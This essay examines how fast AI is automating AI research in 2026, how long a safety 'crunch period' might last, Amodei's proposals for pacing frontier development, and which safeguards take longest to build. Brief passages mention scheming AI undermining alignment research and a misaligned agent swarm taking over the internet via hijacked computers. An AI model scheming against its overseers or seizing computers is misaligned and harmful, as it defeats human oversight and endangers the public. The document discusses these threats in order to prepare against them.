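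To produce the August figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated them. The ratings may be too high because a Claude model was rating work done by Claude models. Staff may also have given AI the easiest tasks first, so the next 26% could take longer.

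### What a doubling implies about researchers

Neither measure is specific to safety research, but METR's can give a rough idea of how much faster researchers now work. Cotra argues that they must be working much more than twice as fast as before. A model's capability depends on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If that computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

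Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. Cotra combines the two in the same way as Redwood Research's formula, but with an exponent of 0.5 for each. If researchers have no extra computing power, they need four to nine times as much labour to make progress two to three times faster, because the labour required rises with the square of the speedup. She raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour, the range before that adjustment would be 3.5 to 7.4 times.

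Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR trial, which she described to 80,000 Hours, AI tools slowed software developers down, but the developers thought the tools had made them faster. Kwa concluded from the growth in merged code only that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, and others at METR disagree with him. His estimate leaves out other uses of AI and covers an earlier quarter, so it does not contradict Cotra's.

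Suppose safety researchers also work ten times as fast as they used to. With Redwood's exponents and no extra computing power, alignment research that once needed ten years would take about 34 months, or 12 months if it consisted entirely of thinking. So even on Cotra's estimate, today's speed-up would not fit ten years of experiments into one year. The speed-up also brings dangerous capabilities closer, so safety researchers get more done before those capabilities arrive only if their work speeds up more than capability research does.

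### How long the crunch period might last

Forecasts have moved quickly. In the interview published in February 2026, Cotra expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. In November she wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings implied that superintelligence would arrive within a year.

That extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds. Suppose that research speed doubles with each year's worth of progress, measured at the old rate. At today's doubled rate, the next year's worth would take six months, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks. The total would stay under twelve months no matter how many more followed. The pattern would eventually break, because a large training run alone can take three months.

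METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This makes METR's finding, which matters most for the length of the crunch period, one of the hardest to check.

Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI's date for its own automated researcher is March 2028. These dates depend heavily on the assumed growth curve. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, which is odds of 26 to 74. If those odds kept growing as fast as they had since February, Claude would lead more than 90% of the work by February 2027.

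Some forecasters have recently been too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously, but it doesn't mean the next error is likely to be in the same direction.

Amodei dates the sharp acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026. If the crunch period began then, several months of it have already passed. It would end around November 2027 by Cotra's extrapolation, after about 16 months. If research is instead fully automated at the end of 2027, and her earlier estimate of twelve further months holds, the period would last about two and a half years.

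Serious danger could come well before superintelligence. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. If researchers postpone experiments on misaligned agents until then, the experiments may be too dangerous to run.

### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

Under pacing as Amodei describes it, companies would keep training models but would take long enough to align and secure them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In his September essay, he proposes first embedding evaluators in each company. He then asks companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

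The evaluators come first because nobody else could verify that a company had slowed down. They would have roughly the same access as employees and would examine both the training process and the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps to the whole industry. METR's time at Anthropic suggests that evaluators can learn a great deal from such access while the public still has little to examine.

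*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

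Anthropic is starting with less than this. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier". It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) says pretraining was moved from November to January. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary.

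A longer wait lets developers test more fixes one after another. If each fix takes three days to test, they can try four in 14 days and 30 in 90 days. The training delay is shorter than 90 days but comes at a useful time, because developers can change the pretraining data most easily before a run begins.

### How much time the proposals would buy

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has a model of how AI might take over AI research and speed it up. Lifland used it to estimate how much each proposal would delay later milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

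| Measure | Estimate by | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to a later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Lifland | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months, for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Not given | 126 days, for superintelligence |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks, for nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Not given | 37 days, for superintelligence |
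| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | Not given | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities |

The waits add so little time because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. When AI is improving faster, a model that is 60 days old is further behind, which probably explains why the later milestones are delayed more.

Lifland's figures are medians from very wide distributions, and his agreement with Gould and Bostock is weak evidence because all three use the same model. The estimates for the longer wait may also be too high. Lifland assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, but Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models. A company might avoid Amodei's rule by improving its models in many small steps.

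The training delay slows capabilities least because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the effect is slightly larger than the model's estimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in comparison with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. A company can lose much of its lead through a delay that does little to postpone the danger. Its staff can still make the delayed AI model safer if they use the six weeks well.

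Gould and Bostock conclude that these measures would not bring the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Their estimates do not establish that the delay grows in proportion to the wait, but if it did, an extra year would require a wait of almost six months. An agency with the powers Amodei proposes could impose a wait that long, but companies would have much more reason to resist it.

Lifland thinks that even two extra years would be too few and that making the risk very small would take many. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing to China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian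 states to build powerful AI first.

Amodei asserts that good choices can make the risk very small, but Mowshowitz complains that he does not argue for this. Lifland's estimate of "many years" is also a judgement rather than a measurement. METR's data on acceleration cannot settle the dispute, because the answer depends on how much alignment research remains, and nobody knows how to estimate that.

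Amodei and Lifland also disagree about the best way to slow down. Amodei wants to hold back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but prefers to pace research by capping the computing power companies can use for it. Inspectors could enforce a cap by checking chips and how companies used them, while blocking an unsafe model requires someone to judge that it is unsafe. But a cap would need an exemption for safety research, which would give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety.

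### Building the means to slow down

If governments ordered a slowdown tomorrow, they could not know whether everyone had obeyed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures in July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,386 by September. Amodei, Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg all signed it.

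The statement calls for the option of a slowdown rather than an immediate one, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, wants people to build the tools before they need them. Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks such measures will work only if they are international, and he warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

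The signatures are good evidence that many people close to the research take the danger seriously, but they do not bind any company. If the signatories are right that the tools do not exist yet, a plan that relies on slowing down at the last moment depends on work that must start well before then.

### What to prepare first

Plans for the early arrival of powerful AI rely heavily on preparation. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, set two minimum goals in *What's the Short Timeline Plan?* (2025). Developers have to keep their model weights secure, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully scheming. Thieves could run a stolen model without its safeguards, and nobody could trust research done by a scheming AI.

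In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Joshua Clymer (2025) imagines a responsible company that spends most of its early safety resources on preparation and leaves much of the research until AI can speed it up. The company prepares extreme security, gets ready to obtain safety research from AI, and raises awareness of the risks. This is a case for deferring the research but not the preparation. But the two are hard to separate, because a company that wants safety research from AI must know how to check it, and learning how requires some of the most difficult research.

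The most urgent preparations are those that would take a long time even with much more labour. Developing good measures of alignment is probably one of them. Anthropic's agents could reduce ten known failures in days because people had already built and validated benchmarks for them. For an unfamiliar failure, someone first has to work out what to measure. AI can write thousands of test questions overnight, but people still have to show that the test tracks real behaviour.

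Securing model weights also takes time. Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025 and still wanted at least six more weeks for security and alignment work before its next pretraining run. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. AI can find and repair software flaws much faster than people can, but a company may also have to replace equipment and change how its staff work with the model.

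Early warning should be easier to arrange. Brinsa recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This assessment became public on 5 November, almost four months later. That delay would take up nearly a third of a twelve-month crunch period. Evaluators who already worked inside the company and published regularly could shorten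 it without any scientific advance.

Experienced embedded evaluators can start quickly, but new ones may need years of training. If several companies take on evaluators at once, they and their own safety teams will compete for the same small group of experts. AI can help less experienced people do technical checks, but it is a poor substitute for expertise when the reviewer's job is to disagree with AI, since even specialists in Anthropic's trial usually followed their agent.

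A company that already owns chips can reassign them to safety work within days. OpenAI moved resources towards safety during its two-week pause in August. But the company needs to make a commitment beforehand that executives cannot easily reverse, which OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked. Universities and governments have a harder problem, since they may have to buy or build computing capacity before they can check a company's work independently.

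Laws and agreements usually take longest. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with many of its requirements following later. Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions in the United States as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift, but Congress has also been arguing over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would let them act without waiting for Congress. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline is much easier to agree on than a limit on research.

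| What has to exist | Evidence on lead time | Long-lead item? |
|---|---|---|
| Good measures of alignment | No reliable estimate for unfamiliar failures | Probably |
| Security for model weights | More than one or two years for isolated networks, if Anthropic is right | Yes |
| Early warning of rapid progress | 11 weeks for METR's investigation, once it had access | No |
| Trained evaluators and reviewers | Several years for a doctorate, less for experienced people | Yes |
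| Reserved computing power | Days or weeks for chips a company already owns | No, for AI companies |
| Laws | More than three years for the EU's AI Act | Yes |
| Tools for an international slowdown | No reliable estimate | Probably |
| Physical stockpiles, Cotra's example | Factories and supplies limited COVID-19 vaccine production despite heavy funding | Often |

A 60-day wait might bring roughly four extra months, which would help most with preparations that are nearly finished. In that time, evaluators could complete another investigation like METR's, or a company could train and test another large model. A law that takes three years would still come too late unless legislators had already done most of the work.
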